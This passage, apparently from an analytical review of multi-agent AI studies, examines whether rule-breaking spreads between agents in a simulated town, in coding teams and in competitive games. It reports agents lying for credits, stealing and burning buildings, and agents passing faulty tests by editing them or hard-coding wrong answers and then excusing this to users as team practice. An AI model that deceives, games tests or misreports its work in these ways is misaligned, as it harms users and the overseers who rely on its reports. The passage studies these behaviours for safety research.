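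It is also unclear how much the debaters were reacting to each other. The competitive prompt introduced a single winner, a zero-sum game and the threat of removal all at once, and any of these could have made an agent boast before it read anything from its rivals. The best evidence of escalation comes from a version in which the agents voted on which proposal was worst. Voting made the debates less competitive overall, much as the fair judge did. But over successive rounds, as agents were eliminated, the votes became more aggressive, and agents more often marked others down to protect themselves. They may have been responding to earlier attacks or to the growing risk of being eliminated next.

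## Rule-breaking in a simulated town of mixed models

The programmers in Anthropic's experiment were copies of one model and interacted for four hours. Models from competing companies may have to interact for much longer. In *Emergence World*, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, such models shared a town for 15 days.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five versions of the town, each with the same ten characters, in roles such as "risk researcher" and "conflict mediator". Four versions each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed the models, with three Gemini, three Grok, two GPT-5-mini and two Claude agents.

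Agents lost energy over time and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also steal up to ten credits at a time from anyone nearby. Besides talking, writing blogs and voting on laws, agents could punch and threaten each other and set buildings on fire.

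The prompt called violence criminal and theft illegal, but it also gave agents a reason to be violent. They had to maintain a score called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it. Nobody enforced the rules. Agents could report crimes at a police station, but according to *Guardrails Between Agents*, the reports had no effect.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
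|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules but did too little to keep themselves alive, and died within a week.

These outcomes don't show whether crime benefited the agents. One of the two violent towns survived intact and the other died out, as did one of the two peaceful towns, while the other peaceful town survived intact. In the mixed town, Mira, one of the two worst offenders, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. The two Claude agents were apparently among the three survivors, since they wrote a welcome letter to a planned newcomer who would have raised the population from three to four.

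### The Claude agents' three offenses

The result for those two Claude agents drew the most attention. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's announcement of the study, reports that Claude agents had been peaceful on their own but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company takes this as a sign that agents that behave well alone may pick up harmful habits from those around them when they have to keep up or stay alive. News sites repeated this, including the Chinese site 虎嗅网 in *AI社会实验* (2026).

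The paper's own counts make this much less dramatic. The two Claude agents committed 3 offenses in 8,168 actions, or 0.04%, compared with none in the Claude town. One of them, Kade, committed all three on the same day against Flora, a Gemini agent that had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

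This looks more like retaliation, as on the shared machine, than a habit picked up from others. If Kade had learned that theft was a good way to survive, it would probably have stolen from other agents too, and on other days.

The comparison with Kade's record in the Claude town is also weak. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town but 1,826 in the Claude town. At the same rate per action, it would have committed 1.3 offenses there on average, and none in about a quarter of runs. Because its three offenses came in a single burst, a run with no offenses would be even more likely.

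The Claude agents used deception, a nonviolent form of ruthlessness, even before they met other models. A language model searched the logs of every town for lies, and the researchers checked what it found against records such as credit balances. The Claude town had the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. In each, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when it still had some.

The mixed town is weak evidence of whether the other models made the Claude agents behave better or worse, because it had only two Claude agents. Their three offenses could suggest that the other models corrupted them. But they committed none of the town's 12 confirmed deceptions, ten of which came from Gemini agents, and by the same reasoning this could suggest that the other models improved them. Comparing their honesty with the Claude town is also unreliable, because the lies there came in a few bursts,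 with a plea sent to five neighbors counted as five deceptions.

The Claude town may not have been the most dishonest, because false claims about credits are easy to check. Half of the 16 suspected deceptions in the Gemini town were about things that left no record.

### A larger change towards restraint

The other models' offense rates changed as follows:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
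|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The drop in Grok's offense rate was about a hundred times as large as the rise in Claude's. The three Grok agents committed 10 offenses in 2,277 actions in the mixed town. At the rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105.

Ruthlessness didn't spread much within the mixed town, either. Flora and Mira, both Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 offenses in the paper's breakdown. The other eight agents committed 21 in total. Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed only three of those, although its role description called for creating conflict, including through "physical confrontations".

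If each model had kept to the rate in its own town, the mixed town would have had about 385 offenses instead of 237. But Emergence AI gives a total of 352 for the mixed town, which is much closer to 385, and neither source explains why the two totals differ. The paper also lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another, so many of the 115 missing offenses may be Flora's. If Gemini agents committed all 115, their rate would be 6.4%, higher than in their own town, and the fall in Grok's rate would be unaffected.

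Akkil and colleagues suggest that Grok agents behaved better because they were surrounded by a "low-violation majority", but elsewhere they describe the Claude agents as exposed to a "high-violation majority". If the same neighbors can be described either way, this explanation would fit a change in behavior in either direction.

### Why neither change is established

Akkil and colleagues say their observations are illustrations, not causal claims about the models. They ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but the offense rates come from one run per town. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes 79 runs of a re-created version with only Grok agents, where results varied a lot between runs with identical rules.

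The roles are a more specific problem, because Grok's rate of 4.6% is an average over all ten characters and its agents played only three of them in the mixed town. Anchor, the character told to create conflict, ran on Gemini there. In the Grok town, the first fight in the published log began when Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor immediately punched back.

In one of the studies in *Guardrails Between Agents*, a single agent committed between 86% and 100% of all crimes, largely because of its prompt. Giving such a role to a different model could therefore greatly lower Grok's crime rate without any Grok agent becoming more peaceful.

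The rates also cover different periods. The Grok town lasted less than four days, so its rate covers a short, very violent period in which agents kept avenging earlier attacks. The mixed town lasted all 15 days, though most of its agents did not last that long. Grok agents there may have had fewer attacks to avenge, which would make them less violent even if their norms hadn't changed.

Deaths also make it harder to explain why crime in the mixed town eventually stopped rising. Akkil and colleagues mention growing restraint as one possible reason, but seven of the ten agents had died by then, leaving fewer to commit crimes.

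The results also might not carry over to other models. All four models are now old, and the researchers chose cheap versions because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing.

### How to test for contagion

Researchers could already use the published logs to make a better comparison between the three characters that Grok played in the mixed town and the same three in the Grok town over the same days.

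To show that ruthlessness spreads between agents, researchers would need to run the mixed town many times and change only the number of aggressive agents, from none to perhaps five. The aggressive agents should follow a script so that they behave the same way in every run, and the other agents should keep the same models and roles. If ruthlessness spreads, the other agents should commit more offenses as the number of aggressive agents rises.

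The test should also separate copying from retaliation. In some runs, the aggressors could attack everyone except Kade, which would only see or hear about the attacks. Kade would be copying if it then began stealing from agents that had not harmed it, and retaliating if it turned violent only in runs where it was a victim and only against its attackers.

This would take a lot of runs. If 10% of Kades turned to crime in a peaceful town and 40% in a violent one, researchers would need roughly 30 runs of each town to have a good chance of detecting even this large difference.

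They would also have to watch for agents that do harm because someone has deceived them, which can happen without the agents becoming any more ruthless. In a second season of the simulation, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group, according to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*.

Simpler experiments have already varied the share of agents with fixed behavior. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports that cooperation declined from round to round when no agent was committed to it. When 10% of agents always cooperated, the decline almost stopped, and at 20%, cooperation grew. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) put two, four or five agents that always dismissed security alerts into groups of 12. The more of these agents a group had, the more alerts the others dismissed. However,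 the prompt rewarded agents for matching each other.

### Teammates who admit to cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran the best test so far of whether agents pick up bad conduct from each other. They assigned the agents' companions at random, forming 420 teams, each with three copies of one model and a fourth member that followed a script. They used seven models and published their hypotheses in advance.

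Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the instructions. In one task, the program had to identify leap years, but the faulty test required it to count 1900 as one. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the faulty test or by adding a special case to the program that returned the wrong answer. Each agent also read in its prompt that it had already failed three times.

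Once all three agents had run the tests, the scripted teammate in some teams admitted in the team's chat that it had cheated and added that "everyone does it". In others, it said in the chat that it had left the test failing and had explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. The table shows how many agents cheated.

| Model | Teammate silent | Teammate honest | Teammate cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
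| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

Both kinds of message had an effect that chance is unlikely to explain, and the honest message had the larger effect. Most of the change came from DeepSeek. The other six models either cheated at about the same rate whatever the teammate had done, or changed too little to rule out chance.

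GPT-5.6 Sol's agents could not have been influenced by the teammate's admission because they never read it, and 86% of them had already cheated before the teammate posted it. The Claude agents usually read the admission, but none of them cheated, and about nine in ten told the user what the teammate had done.

Agents also adopted the excuse that cheating was normal. After a teammate admitted to cheating, 36% of the DeepSeek agents that cheated made this excuse, compared with 2% when the teammate was silent. One told its user that it was "following the team's established practice", referring to a single message from a stranger.

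The messages could have worked partly by telling agents that the test was faulty. Both messages mentioned the fault, so comparing them largely removes this problem. DeepSeek's rates still differed by 53 percentage points between the two.

The evidence is weaker for teams that mixed models, as the town did. Ozer and colleagues ran 60 such teams. After a teammate's admission, 43 of 60 agents cheated, compared with 36 of 60 when the teammate was silent. That difference could easily be due to chance. An honest teammate didn't reduce cheating in these teams.

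### Would it keep spreading?

For cheating to keep spreading through a large population, each new cheater has to persuade at least one more agent to cheat, on average. A teammate's admission raised DeepSeek's cheating rate by 20 percentage points, which amounts to 0.6 extra cheaters per admission in a team of three. The average across all seven models was only 0.1.

Most new cheaters also didn't mention it in the chat. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything there, and most posts pointed out the faulty test. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another real agent had posted, 30 of the 46 that read a post cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that didn't read one (60%). The rates are similar, so there is no clear sign that cheating spread from one real agent to another.

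A larger audience could change this. If 100 DeepSeek agents read the same admission and responded as these did, an extra 20 would cheat, and one or two of those might post admissions of their own.

The agents in this experiment weren't competing, and cheating didn't harm their teammates. The experiment shows that some models copy rule-breaking, but an agent that copies a shortcut might not copy an attack on a rival.

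### Playing against a malicious opponent

An experiment by IBM researchers comes closer to competition. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents played five rounds of a social dilemma and talked before each move. One player answered yes-or-no questions about its attitudes before and after the game. Its prompt described it as a competitive game player and included little else.

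In some games the other two players had the same prompt. In other games, one was told to be benevolent and the other to win by any means necessary, including lying. The table shows the change in the first player's score for Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others), which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Two neutral opponents | One malicious, one benevolent |
|---|---|---|
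| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Llama's answers changed mainly when it had a malicious opponent. More than half of DeepSeek's increase also appeared with neutral opponents, so playing a competitive game was enough to change its answers. The other two models hardly responded to the malicious player. These results cover only answers to questions, and a player that expresses more ruthless attitudes won't necessarily defect more in its next game.

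In both experiments, the influence depended heavily on which model was exposed to it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found the same for ordinary judgments, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. It measured how far each of seven models moved towards a dissenting answer from another model. The size of the shift depended more on which model received the answer than on which model gave it. Mixing models made some easier to influence and others harder.

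An owner may be able to protect an agent without controlling which other agents it interacts with. Chang and colleagues first tried repeating the player's original prompt at every turn. This made things worse. Llama's score rose by 0.45 and DeepSeek's by 0.38, perhaps because the prompt kept reminding the player that it was competitive. They then added statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. With these reminders, Llama's score rose by only 0.04 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.02.
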